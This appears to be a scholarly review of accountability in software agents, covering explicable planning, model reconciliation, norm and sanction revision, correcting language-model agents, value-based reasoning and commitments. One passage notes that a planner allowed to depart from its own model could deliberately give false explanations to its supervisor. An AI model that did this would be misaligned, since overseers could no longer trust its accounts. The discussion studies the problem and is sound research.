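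Most tasks involve several standards. A taxi firm might require drivers only to be punctual enough but to use as little fuel as possible, so an account-taker has to judge the two differently. Standards also need revising as people learn what agents can do. If a standard is too strict, good agents will keep failing inquiries, and if it is too lax, poor work will pass. Cranefield and Oren leave open how an account-taker should revise standards.

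Even when an agent misses the standard, an inquiry may not be worth the effort. Suppose the passenger whose taxi was 31 minutes late missed a £400 flight and thinks a complaint has a one-in-four chance of recovering the money. The complaint is then worth £100 on average, which justifies an hour of writing letters. A passenger with no flight to catch has much less to gain.

The wider benefits, such as protecting later customers, are harder to estimate, and Cranefield and Oren note that the models for predicting them are often speculative. Seeking an account may also use shared resources, such as an ombudsman's time. A software account-taker that considered only its own losses would ignore a small delay that affects thousands of passengers, but investigating every delay would waste everyone's time.

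### Bad luck and best practice

Almost any failure has some unlucky cause, so an account-giver could always blame chance. Comparing its conduct with best practice limits this excuse, because the account-taker can ask what a competent party would have prepared for. The council with drains built for a once-in-20-years downpour could use the same comparison to defend itself after a much rarer flood.

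Rarity alone is a weak defence, because a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). The council's better argument is that it chose a level of risk in advance and that other competent councils accept the same level. The taxi driver on the motorway would find it harder to blame bad luck, since a delay with a one-in-ten chance is foreseeable and the ring road would have avoided it.

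Best practice also changes, partly because of inquiries. Once operators know that a two-hour-old map can be useless after an earthquake, the next operator can't claim to be surprised. An agent that stores best practice only as norms, without their justifications and evidence, can show that it followed standard practice but can't recognise when the reasons for it no longer apply.

### Acting as expected or explaining the surprise

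People's expectations also depend on what they believe about the situation. A passenger who thinks the motorway is clear will be puzzled when the driver takes the ring road. In explicable planning, an agent avoids such surprises by choosing a plan that makes sense given the observer's beliefs, even if another plan would be better. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a score for how explicable a plan is, based on how far it is from the plans the observer expects.

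Alternatively, the agent can keep its plan and correct the observer's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A model here describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with their conditions, effects and costs. The agent looks for the smallest set of corrections to the observer's model that makes its plan the best one in that model too.

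Suppose a delivery robot can reach a clinic by three routes, and its supervisor has different estimates of how long they take:

| Route | Robot's model | Supervisor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Hill road | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Canal path | 32 minutes | 50 minutes |

The robot's best route is the hill road, but the supervisor expects it to take the bridge. If the robot takes the bridge to meet that expectation, the delivery takes ten minutes longer than necessary, assuming the robot's figures are right.

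With model reconciliation, the robot takes the hill road and explains that the bridge takes 40 minutes. The supervisor's figures are then 40, 33 and 50 minutes, so they also think the hill road is best. The robot needs to correct only one figure, although the two models differ on all three routes.

However, this explanation stops working if the supervisor later learns that the canal path takes 32 minutes, because they still think the hill road takes 33. The robot can prevent this by also correcting the supervisor's figure for the hill road. With the bridge at 40 and the hill road at 30, the hill road stays best whether or not the supervisor learns about the canal path. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if correcting the remaining differences can't undo it.

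To find the smallest explanation, their program starts with the person's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections. They tested it on standard planning problems, creating the person's model by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. Two or three corrections were enough in block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, while logistics problems with five differences required four or five.

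The search slows sharply as the number of differences increases. In the block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Neither is likely in practice. There may also be more than one smallest explanation, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

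*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the person's question into a constraint on the planning problem. For example, the supervisor could ask what would happen if the robot had to use the canal path. The planner would return a 32-minute plan, and the supervisor would see that the hill road saves two minutes. This method doesn't require a model of the supervisor's beliefs, but the supervisor has to think of the question.

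It matters for accountability whether the robot acts as its supervisor expects or corrects those expectations. If it always does what the supervisor expects, the supervisor may never learn that the bridge is slow, and patients will keep waiting longer than necessary. Matching expectations makes more sense where surprise is dangerous, for instance when people and robots share a narrow road.

Model reconciliation has the opposite problem, because every correction moves the person's beliefs towards the robot's. Suppose a crew has just repaired the bridge and the robot doesn't know. The search would produce the same explanation, and the supervisor would come to believe something false. An account-taker must therefore be able to correct the robot's model too. Chakraborti and colleagues mention this possibility but don't develop it. They also warn that a planner allowed to depart from its own model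 could deliberately give false explanations.

### Changing the agent after an account

In the 2018 requirements, a meta-cognitive agent doesn't have to monitor its own thinking, only to make the changes that an accountability dialogue demands, for example on its principal's advice. Cranefield and colleagues list five things that might change. After S1's late delivery, the operator could ask for any of these:

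- *A plan*: before taking a detour, S1 asks a drone to check it.
- *The way it selects plans*: S1 prefers a route with a second way out to a slightly shorter one without.
- *The way it handles failure*: when S1 is blocked, it asks another robot to take over the delivery while it waits.
- *A norm*: S1 may request a mapping flight when its map is more than an hour old.
- *A value*: S1 gives more weight to the survival of the wounded than to saving drone flights.

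Some of these changes affect far more decisions than others. The new plan affects only detours, whereas the new weight affects every decision in which survival competes with saving flights. The narrowest change that would have prevented the failure is usually safer because its effects are easier to predict. S1 could test each proposed change by replaying its decision from the trace to see whether it would now act differently.

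How easily an agent can change depends on where it stores its norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues store them among the agent's beliefs, so its plans can add or remove norms while the program is running. Winikoff and colleagues turn norms into plans before the program runs. A programmer can add a norm without rewriting much, as they show with a rule that passengers travelling on cheaper tickets must carry proof of their entitlement. But an agent would have to add plans to its own program to adopt a new norm while running, which they leave for future work.

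Cranefield and colleagues also ask whether one level of meta-cognition is enough. An agent that accepts a harmful order may need to change both the plan or norm that the order altered and, at a second level, how it decides which orders to accept.

### Revising norms and sanctions automatically

When many agents follow the same norms, a supervising program can look for norms that aren't working. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) point out that it is hard to design norms that achieve their objectives in every situation, and that the objectives may change. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a program that continuously monitors agents, compares their behaviour with the norms in force and selects norms to revise. The norms have conditions, deadlines and sanctions that work like fines.

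Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, developed a method that revises a norm by changing its sanction:

1. The program records whether agents obey the norm and whether the system achieves its objectives.
2. It uses these records to update a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network estimates how obeying or violating the norm relates to achieving the objectives.
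3. It chooses a new sanction with one of two search strategies, which use the network and some knowledge of the agents' preferences.
4. It enforces the new sanction and continues monitoring.

Suppose a norm sets a speed limit and the objective is to avoid traffic jams. If traffic flows well on 90% of days when drivers obey the limit and on 60% when they don't, a higher fine may be worth trying. If both figures are 70%, a higher fine would probably cost drivers money without improving traffic. Drivers' preferences help set the size of the fine, since a £20 fine won't deter someone who would pay £30 to arrive earlier.

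In a traffic simulator, the two strategies converged faster than strategies that didn't use this information, but this doesn't show how real drivers would respond or whether they would consider the fines fair. Dell'Anna and colleagues (2022) go beyond sanctions and use data from the running system to write and revise the prohibitions themselves.

A sanction can also have unintended effects. Suppose the train operator raises the fine so that the expected cost of travelling without a ticket is 2.5. The agent that counts a ticket as 2 will stop travelling without one. But driving also costs 2, so the agent may drive instead of buying a ticket.

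These methods improve norms without asking anyone for an account. The program can learn that drivers often break a speed limit, but statistics alone may not explain why. If most of the drivers are in ambulances, asking them would show that the norm needs an exemption, whereas a program with data only on violations might raise the fine. But an inquiry into one late robot can't show how a norm performs over thousands of trips. An organisation could use the statistics to find norms that need attention, then question some of the agents before changing the norms.

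### Correcting a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually has no plan library or list of norms that a person can edit. Someone who wants to correct it can give it an instruction, store a note in its memory or have the model retrained:

| Correction | What changes | How long it lasts | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text in the prompt | As long as the text stays in the prompt | Read the prompt and test the agent |
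| Stored memory | A note that the software can add to later prompts | Across tasks, if the software retrieves it when needed | Read the note and test the agent |
| Retraining | The numerical weights inside the model | Until someone replaces or retrains the model | Test the agent |

An instruction is quick to give and easy to withdraw, but it may not last through a long task. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which automatic summaries of the prompt dropped most of users' constraints. Those tests measured only whether the summaries kept the instructions, and an agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its prompt.

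A stored note can remain available after the task ends, but the software has to recognise when the note is relevant. For example, the agent might not retrieve a note about emailing clients when it sends a client a calendar invitation.

Retraining doesn't depend on keeping or finding a piece of text, but it affects everyone who uses the model, so it is a drastic response to one person's complaint. It can also change behaviour that nobody complained about. The weights contain no separate entry for the new rule, so an account-taker can't look it up as they could in a BDI agent.

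For all three methods, an agent's reply that it has understood is weak evidence that it will behave differently, so the account-taker needs to test the correction in new situations. If an operator tells an agent not to email clients without approval, useful tests would include a different client, a text message instead of an email, and a request two hundred steps later, after the software has summarised the prompt. The operator should also check that the agent still emails colleagues without asking, because an agent that had stopped sending anything would pass the other tests.

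The operator can enforce some rules with a separate program instead of relying on the model to follow them. Such a program, like the one Nian and colleagues built to check each tool call, could block any email to a client unless an approval is on record. This correction stays in force even if the prompt changes. But it works only for rules that ordinary code can check, so it wouldn't help with an instruction such as "be more tactful with anxious clients".

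### When corrections make things worse

Every remedy that adds a step slows later work. Suppose that after one late delivery, an operator requires 20 robots to spend five minutes checking their maps before each of their ten daily trips. The checks take 1,000 minutes of robot time a day, or almost 17 hours. If only four of the robots work where the ground is unstable, limiting the rule to them reduces the total to 200 minutes.

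The norms in Meneguzzi and colleagues' system can also limit the overhead, because each norm has conditions that activate it and conditions that end it. The map check could start with an earthquake alert and end when drones have remapped the area, so nobody would have to remember to remove the rule.

The advice may also be wrong, as it was when the operator in the earthquake scenario postponed the drones' maintenance. An agent could simulate a proposed change and report any harmful effects before adopting it, but the simulation can show only effects that its model covers. If the drones' model left out wear, their simulation would have shown better maps and no breakdowns. Agents should also keep the previous version of anything they change and record who ordered the change and why, so that people can later investigate the change and reverse it.

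Finally, an agent can become too responsive to whoever complains. Cranefield and Oren borrow Koppell's distinction, from public administration, between people's demands, which an organisation can find out by asking, and their needs, which are the goals it ought to pursue for them. They imagine a news agent that adds links to fact-checking websites because its readership is falling, then removes them because few people click on them. Readers may not demand these links, but a service meant to keep them well informed might still need to provide them. A delivery robot that changed its route after every complaint would similarly favour neighbourhoods where people know how to complain.

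The 2018 definition gives some protection against this, since the agent changes on its principal's advice. Other people's complaints could then go to the principal as evidence, without changing the agent directly. But this doesn't protect people from a principal who wants changes at their expense. A delivery company might tell its robots to block pavements to save time, and a robot that simply followed its principal would comply.

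## How can an agent take account of human values?

A delivery robot that blocks a pavement to save time may finish its task without breaking any norm, but people can still object that it ignored pedestrians' safety. A value is something that a person or group considers important and uses to rank actions, such as safety, privacy, health or fairness.

In 2018, Cranefield and colleagues wrote that agents whose actions affect people must consider the values of those they serve, both in their decisions and in their answers. Even a truthful answer can harm a value such as privacy. For example, a robot could explain a late delivery by naming the patient whose medicine it delivered first.

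Norms can protect some values, but one value may affect many decisions that no single norm would connect. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield et al., 2017) gives the example of someone who is trying to lose weight and eats cake on their birthday. Their concern for health doesn't rule out the cake, but it is a reason to walk to the shop instead of driving.

### Choosing a meal by its effects on values

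The agent in *No Pizza for You* is a BDI agent that looks after an elderly person and has to provide a meal. The programmer annotates its plans with their effects on four values: desire (giving the user what they want), health, wealth and sustainability. Adding up the annotations for each meal gives these totals:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
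| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

The figures for the local shop are averages, because the trip is on foot in good weather and by car in bad weather, and the two are equally likely. Eating pizza lowers health by 5 and walking raises it by 4, so the average effect on health is −5 + 0.5 × 4 = −3.

For each value v, the agent also stores a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. A third number, the salience sal(v), sets how much the value matters for the present goal. The agent works out what the levels would be after each meal and chooses the meal with the lowest score:

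```
score  =  sum over all values v of   sal(v) × ( max{ T(v) − S(v), 0 } )²
```

Squaring the shortfall makes a badly neglected value count for much more than a slightly neglected one. A value that has reached its target adds nothing to the score, even if it rises further.

In the main example, all four targets are 100, all four values have the same salience, and the starting levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues report that the agent chooses the local pizza. But the printed formula and figures give a different result:

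```
Frozen meal:          40² + 27² + 65²    =   6,554
Toast:                60² + 21² + 60²    =   7,641
Local pizza:          53² + 40² + 71.5²  ≈   9,521
Multinational pizza:  55² + 30² + 85²    =  11,150
```

Desire starts above its target, so pizza's main advantage doesn't count and the frozen meal should rank well above pizza. Either some of the printed figures are wrong or the program does something the paper doesn't describe.

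The paper reports three other cases. If all four values are equally important, the agent chooses the frozen meal, and the formula gives the same result when every level starts at 80. If wealth overrides everything else, it chooses toast. If wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter, it chooses the multinational's pizza, which the paper attributes to the cost saving. That pizza is cheaper than the local one, but the frozen meal is cheaper still and healthier. Only the user's desire for pizza can make the agent choose it over the frozen meal, so an agent that cited the saving would mislead its user. The user could discover this by asking why it didn't serve the frozen meal.

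This kind of check is possible because the annotations and levels are explicit. They also supply the preferences that many BDI agents lack when explaining a choice. The agent passes the calculation to a standard solver, which took only about a quarter of a second. The solver evaluates whole courses of action because an early choice, such as pizza, limits the later ones.

However, the programmer has to prepare the plans for the solver before the agent runs, and nobody can update them while it is running. An account-taker who wanted a new plan as a remedy would have to wait for a new version of the program.

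The agent's design follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as achievement and benevolence, opposite each other. Its designers also assume that two conflicting values can't both be important at the same time. But people often need help with a decision because two conflicting values both matter to them.

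Schwartz's theory is common in this field. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles and found that many refer to the theory without using all ten of its value types. Leaving some out may undermine the theory, which is largely about how the values support and oppose one another. Other articles never define "value".

### Arguments before different audiences

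The meal planner combines all the values into one score, so a large gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, uses only a ranking. He extends Dung's theory of arguments that attack one another by attaching a value to each argument. He also adds audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own way. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker:

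```
A defeats B for audience a   if and only if

     A attacks B,  and
     a does not rank the value of B above the value of A
```

Suppose a care robot notices that a man living alone hasn't taken his heart tablets for two days. There are two arguments about what it should do:

- T: The robot should tell his daughter, because he may be in danger. (Safety)
- K: The robot should keep quiet, because he asked it not to share medical details. (Privacy)

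The robot can't do both, so each argument attacks the other. In Dung's original theory this is a stalemate. With audiences, there is a verdict for each person:

| Audience | Ranking | Does K defeat T? | Does T defeat K? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Safety above privacy | No | Yes | Tell her |
| Father | Privacy above safety | Yes | No | Keep quiet |

Two people can disagree even when they accept all the same facts and neither has made a mistake in logic. Bench-Capon thinks many disputes in law and politics are like this. Someone who wants higher taxes to promote equality and someone who wants lower taxes to promote enterprise can each accept that the other's policy would work and that its aim is good.

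Facts are different, because wanting something to be true doesn't make it true. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain that factual arguments usually promote a special value, truth, which every audience must therefore rank first. Suppose the robot learns that the man's doctor stopped the tablets on Monday. This third argument attacks T. Truth outranks safety even for the daughter, so T fails and she has to accept K. An argument that every audience accepts, whatever its ranking, is called objectively acceptable. The robot should look for arguments of this kind first, because they can settle a dispute without anyone changing their values.

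Working out which arguments succeed for a single audience is quick and nearly always gives exactly one answer. If a loop of attacks involves more than one value, at least one argument in it attacks an argument that promotes a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the loop. A stalemate is possible only in a loop where every argument promotes the same value. Finding out whether an argument succeeds for every possible audience is much harder, since ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

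Designers have to specify the attacks carefully. If K attacked T but T didn't attack K, the daughter would reject the attack and accept both arguments, so the robot would have reason both to tell her and to keep quiet. Another limitation is that each argument can promote only one value, although telling the daughter might serve both the father's safety and her peace of mind. *Preference based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* removes this limitation.

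The father may also deny that telling his daughter would make him safer, perhaps because she lives abroad and never answers her phone. In the basic framework, he can't challenge this link between an argument and its value because it is fixed. In *Arguments about Values*, Verheij (2013) lets people argue about the link itself. An account-taker needs to be able to challenge the link, because otherwise an agent could defend almost anything by attaching a highly ranked value to it.

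### Where the ranking comes from

All of these methods need someone to supply the values and their importance. The simplest way is to ask people, but they find it hard to say what their values are, and they may mean different things by the same word. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) says there are many competing formulas for measuring income inequality alone. An agent that knows someone ranks equality first still has to know which kind of equality they mean.

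Osman and her colleagues are therefore trying to learn what values mean to a particular group. They are compiling patient cases with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Each case describes the patient's condition, the action taken and how the condition changed. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, harmed or didn't affect each of four values from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy and justice. A program then searches for the formulas that best match the doctors' judgments. The study was still under way when Osman described it and had not yet shown how well the formulas match.

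An agent can also infer values from what people do. This is less intrusive than asking, but most choices have several possible explanations. Someone who picks the frozen meal over the local pizza could care most about health, wealth or sustainability, because the frozen meal is better for all three. If they then pick toast over the frozen meal, health is no longer a good explanation, but wealth and sustainability still fit. They may also have picked toast only because they had run out of frozen meals.

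In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) write that people make short-term compromises, so a single choice may go against a value they hold firmly. Some systems infer a group's values from text, including news articles and books. Large language models similarly pick up values from their training data, and these tend to be the predominant ones. Their suggestions may therefore be of little use to a person from a culture with other values.

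Discussion is slower, but people can correct the agent as they go. In the care robot's case, the father might say that he doesn't mind his daughter knowing about emergencies but doesn't want a daily report. Neither a ranking of privacy against safety nor a record of his past choices would contain that distinction.

It isn't clear which of these methods is most accurate. Osman gives no error rates for the work she describes, and accuracy is hard to define because there is often no correct ranking to compare with. Predicting someone's next choice is one test, but an agent could pass it by learning their bad habits. It would be better to also show the person the inferred ranking and some decisions that follow from it, and ask whether they agree that the ranking is theirs.

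### From value-aligned to value-aware

Most research in this area aims at value alignment, or making a system behave according to human values. Osman proposes a more demanding aim, which she calls value awareness. A value-aware system identifies and understands a person's values, abides by them, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of those values. A system could be aligned without being value-aware, for instance if its designers had removed every harmful option.

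Osman considers explanation, which the 2018 requirement also covers, the least developed part of her programme. To give explanations something definite to refer to, she and Mark d'Inverno organise values in a tree. Abstract values branch into more concrete ones, and the branches end in properties that a program can check. For example, "health" might branch into "nutrition" and then into "ate at least one hot meal today". If the agent claims to have protected someone's health, that person can see what it measured and object that a hot meal isn't enough.

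The programme also covers groups of agents, for which researchers look for norms that promote chosen values, and tools that help people understand their own decisions. Osman's group is working with the same hospital to develop a system that would show medical staff how well the likely outcomes of a possible treatment fit the four values. A similar system would help train firefighters, whose own values may differ from their department's.

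Tzeng and Dignum think some systems, such as robot vacuum cleaners, don't need all this. That may be true of the cleaning, but a vacuum cleaner that maps a home with a camera also affects its owner's privacy. A better guide is whether the agent's actions affect something people care about, which was the condition in 2018.

### When principals disagree

The care robot can calculate what the father's ranking implies and what the daughter's implies, but the calculation doesn't tell it whose ranking to follow. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values might count:

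- the system's direct users
- whoever decides to deploy it
- people affected by its decisions
- the majority of society
- vulnerable groups
- policymakers

They leave open which group should take priority, but insist that combining people's values is a question of fair collective choice, which better optimisation can't resolve.

A small example shows why. Three neighbours share a robot that can follow either of two schedules, and each neighbour rates how well each schedule respects their values, from 0 to 10:

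| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Late | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The robot chooses the early schedule if it maximises the total, and the late one if it protects whoever is worst off. Both rules are reasonable, and the neighbours may disagree about which to use as much as they disagree about the schedule. Averaging their values before choosing would also hide Cleo's strong objection.

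An agent can help the group reach an agreement instead of combining the values itself. Osman suggests argumentation and negotiation for this. Tzeng and Dignum describe a city planner who presents a draft, hears from residents, developers and campaigners, and revises it after they negotiate. Reaching an agreement takes time, so this approach suits a schedule that will last all year better than a decision about missed tablets.

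Someone needs to settle beforehand who decides what when there is no time to negotiate. The father might have the final say about his medical details, except when his life is in immediate danger. The robot should record whose ranking it used and why that person had authority. Otherwise, if the daughter later asks why it kept quiet, it can't show that it was following her father's ranking, and she may think it was careless.

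### When values change

A person's values can change temporarily or permanently. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of someone who drives to work in a storm instead of cycling, and makes up for it by not using the car for a weekend trip. An agent that judged each journey separately would count the drive as a failure. Tzeng and Dignum argue that agents should judge over a long period whether conduct matches a person's values.

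The meal planner can already do some of this because it keeps a running level for each value. If the drive lowers sustainability, later choices that raise it become more attractive. However, the targets stay fixed for the life of the agent. It can respond when a value has been neglected for a while, but it can't detect that the person now cares less about that value unless the person tells it.

Compensation can also become an excuse. Someone who drives every day and always promises to cycle next week has in practice stopped cycling. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary departure becomes a permanent one that needs correcting. An agent could reduce the problem by recording each departure and a date by which it expects to make up for it. If the date passes and that hasn't happened, the agent should ask the person whether their priorities have changed.

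A change in values also makes it harder to judge past conduct. If the father decides in June that his daughter may see his medical details, the robot didn't act wrongly by withholding them in May. As with norms, a fair account has to use the ranking that applied when the agent acted, so the agent must keep old rankings and their dates.

### A principal whose values harm others

The 2018 requirement covers only the values of those the agent serves, so a fully value-aware robot could still block the pavement if it serves a company that cares about speed and cost.

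Value-based argumentation doesn't automatically prevent this either. Bench-Capon recognises that someone may object that a value isn't worth promoting, but he assumes that everyone accepts all the values involved. If a landlord's agent rejected tenants of a certain religion for the sake of "a harmonious building", the framework would treat harmony as a value like any other.

One remedy is to restrict the rankings that the agent may use. Atkinson and Bench-Capon require every audience to rank truth first, and they allow other constraints on the ranking. A city could require every delivery robot to rank pedestrians' safety above speed. The robot's owner could still decide how to weigh speed against cost.

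An agent can also follow a fixed rule, such as Tzeng and Dignum's example of one that forbids doctors to share a patient's records with others without consent. Such rules are transparent and give consistent results, but they tend to oversimplify, and someone has to foresee the exceptions. Giving safety absolute priority causes similar trouble. A robot that avoided every possible risk to pedestrians could not operate at all, so the city would have to say how much risk is acceptable.

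Both remedies depend on someone other than the principal to set and enforce the limits. Pedestrians have no contract with the company and may not know who owns the robot. If they can't demand an account themselves, a regulator or council must be able to do so for them.

### When the agent follows the ranking and misses the point

An agent can meet every numerical target it was given and still not do what the person wanted. In the meal planner, a frozen meal adds 10 to health. If health is at 50 and the target is 100, the agent could reach the target with five frozen meals in a row, as long as they came quickly enough that the level didn't fall between them, but nobody who values health means that. The annotation is a rough guide to one dinner, and the agent treats it as though the benefits add up across meals.

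A value stated in words can also support opposite decisions. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. One person may defend the factory because the jobs help the community, while another opposes it because the pollution harms the community. An agent told to put the community first could justify either position.

Even the highest-ranked value can be a poor guide if the agent considers only the next action. In another of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, a parent who cares about the environment takes the children to school by bicycle before work, arrives late for a meeting and is therefore less willing to support an environmental policy at the company. An agent that always recommended the bicycle would have followed the ranking correctly, even though the policy would have done far more good than avoiding one car journey.

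To catch such errors, Tzeng and Dignum separate verification from validation. Verification checks whether the agent applies the values as its designers specified them, while validation checks whether the results match the values people hold. The five frozen meals would pass verification but fail validation. Validation in the real world may take years, though, and people's values can change in the meantime. The person the agent serves will often be the first to notice that something is wrong, so they need a way to hold it accountable even when it has done everything they asked.

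### Calling an agent to account for a neglected value

An accountability process normally starts when a task goes badly, but an agent can complete every task and still neglect a value. In 2018, Cranefield and colleagues asked how the failure to promote a value could trigger the process, and left the question open. They noted that research on practical argument had linked values to actions but not to accountability.

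In their discussion of responsiveness, Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent is often accountable for a lasting condition as well as for particular tasks. For example, a robot that keeps a shared office kitchen clean should clean it more often before a big deadline, when people make more mess. If the kitchen is filthy, the robot has fallen short even if it completed every scheduled clean. One way to take account of a value such as health or privacy is to treat it as a condition that the agent has to maintain.

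The meal planner already has the numbers for a trigger. Its target is the level it aims for, so it would be too strict to demand an account whenever a value falls below it. The account-taker could instead set a lower level, or floor, and a number of days d:

```
Call for an account of value v
   if   S(v) < floor(v)   on each of the last d days
```

Suppose the user asks for the multinational's pizza every evening and the agent always serves it on time. Health starts at 80, and each pizza lowers it by 5. Ignoring its gradual decline over time, health is 60 after the fourth pizza and 55 after the fifth. If the call comes once health has been below 60 for three days, it comes on the seventh day. No single meal was a failure, and one birthday cake wouldn't have triggered the call.

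A low level for a value such as health doesn't show that the agent did wrong. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, argue that accountability is needed to properly consider outcomes that look ethical or unethical at first sight. The user may have known that the pizza was unhealthy and wanted it anyway. In that case, the right response might be to lower the minimum level for health or to change nothing. But if the agent never mentioned the effect on health, the user could require it to do so in future.

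The trigger has a serious weakness if the agent calculates the levels from its own annotations. If its programmer had wrongly marked pizza as healthy, the agent would report that health was improving. The account-taker needs an independent measure, such as a nurse's monthly check. People also need to be able to complain about a value that the agent doesn't track.

The trace can reveal neglect of a value before anyone suffers. An account-taker could rerun the agent's past decisions with the importance of one value set to zero. If a delivery robot would have chosen the same 200 routes without any regard for pedestrians' safety, that value has had no influence on its choices. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the safest route always being the fastest too. The account-taker can check this by looking for routes where safety and speed conflicted, and asking the robot about those.

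## How do these requirements fit the design of norm-based multiagent systems?

Holding an agent accountable requires rules about who may question it, what they may ask about, and what happens if it doesn't reply. In a normative multiagent system, designers write these rules as norms, just as they use norms to specify when a robot may request a mapping flight. Much of the research on accountability among software agents therefore concerns the rules between agents more than the reasoning inside each one.

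### From a written norm to a sanction

A norm that a program can apply needs a condition, a duty, usually a deadline, and some consequence for failure. It should also specify who owes the duty to whom. One common form is the social commitment, a kind of contract in which a debtor promises a creditor to bring something about if a condition comes true. For example, mapping drone M1 might make a promise to supply robot S1:

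```
C( debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent )

C( M1, S1,  S1 requests a flight at 10:00,
            M1 delivers a new map by 11:00 )
```

Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2017), in *Computational Accountability and Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, describe the states that such a commitment can pass through:

- *Conditional*: S1 hasn't requested a flight, so M1 has nothing to do yet.
- *Detached*: S1 has made the request, and M1 now has to deliver.
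- *Satisfied*: M1 has delivered the map.
- *Violated*: S1 made the request, but M1 can no longer deliver on time or has cancelled.
- *Expired*: S1 can no longer make the request, so M1 is free of the promise.

The deadline is part of the consequent, "M1 delivers a new map by 11:00". If no map has arrived by then, the consequent becomes permanently false and the commitment changes from detached to violated. Only the debtor can create a commitment, whereas an organisation can impose an ordinary obligation.

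A monitoring program updates the state as it receives events, so it needs to receive the relevant ones. If M1 records that it sent the map but S1 never receives it, the two will disagree about whether M1 broke its promise. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh therefore want both parties to be able to observe every condition in a norm.

Designers can enforce some norms by making a breach impossible. A lock can keep an employee out of a laboratory, but it can't stop the employee from telling a competitor what happens there. For this reason, Chopra and Singh hold that a prohibition always depends on sanctions. An organisation of software agents has few sanctions and can usually only expel the offender or pass the complaint to a larger organisation.

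A second norm can specify the sanction for breaking the first. For example, if a nurse must mark clean beds as available, another norm can commit the hospital to demoting a nurse who doesn't. The hospital is then accountable if it ignores the breach.

### Why agents may break norms

Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that the importance of a norm becomes clear when people decide to violate it. For example, if a woman is about to give birth, nobody expects her partner to keep to the speed limit on the way to hospital. People normally use norms to know what to expect from one another, and the exceptions they accept reveal the values behind those norms.

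A system that made every violation impossible would also prevent the justified ones. Chopra and Singh want agents to be free to break any norm, provided they answer for it afterwards. A doctor who misses a routine appointment owes the patient an explanation. If the reason was that another patient needed urgent help, the first patient may trust the doctor more than before. A nurse who saves a life by giving a drug without authorisation may deserve a reward.

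In this approach, a violation entitles someone to an account but doesn't determine the judgment. This is closer to the three phases of accountability than automatically deducting a fine. If agents keep breaking a norm for good reasons, the organisation should consider changing it, perhaps with the methods for revising norms at run time.

### Accountability as a requirement between two parties

Chopra and Singh design sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations deal with one another through software. Their method starts from expectations, such as a group's expectation that the last person out of a room will switch off the lights. Once the organisation recognises an expectation as legitimate, it becomes an accountability requirement, and the others may demand an explanation if the lights stay on. Each requirement makes one principal accountable to another for a consequent (the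 lights being off), given an antecedent (being the last to leave).

The type of norm determines who has to answer:

| Type | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | A seller promises to deliver goods on payment | The seller |
| Dialectical commitment | A seller vouches that it owns the goods | The seller, if the claim is false |
| Authorisation | A factory owner allows a client to visit a restricted site | The owner, if the client can't get in |
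| Prohibition | An employer forbids an employee to reveal secrets | The employee |
| Power | A radiologist empowers a junior colleague to issue diagnoses | The radiologist, if the colleague's diagnosis has no effect |

In the rows on authorisation and power, the party that grants permission has to make sure the recipient can use it. This may be surprising, because people usually think of the recipient as the one who must answer for it.

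They apply the method to Abraham and Reddy's study of a 501-bed hospital. When the emergency department transferred a patient to neurosciences, its charge nurse had to report to the charge nurse there. The receiving nurse was often not ready, so patients waited for hours longer than necessary. By the time the two nurses spoke, the emergency nurse had sometimes forgotten important details.

Chopra and Singh replace the conversation with an electronic report. Neurosciences authorises the emergency department to upload it at any time, and the emergency department makes a commitment in return:

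```
Account-giver:   Emergency
Account-taker:   Neurosciences
Organisation:    the hospital
If:              Emergency is transferring a patient to Neurosciences
Then:            Emergency uploads the patient's report in good time
```

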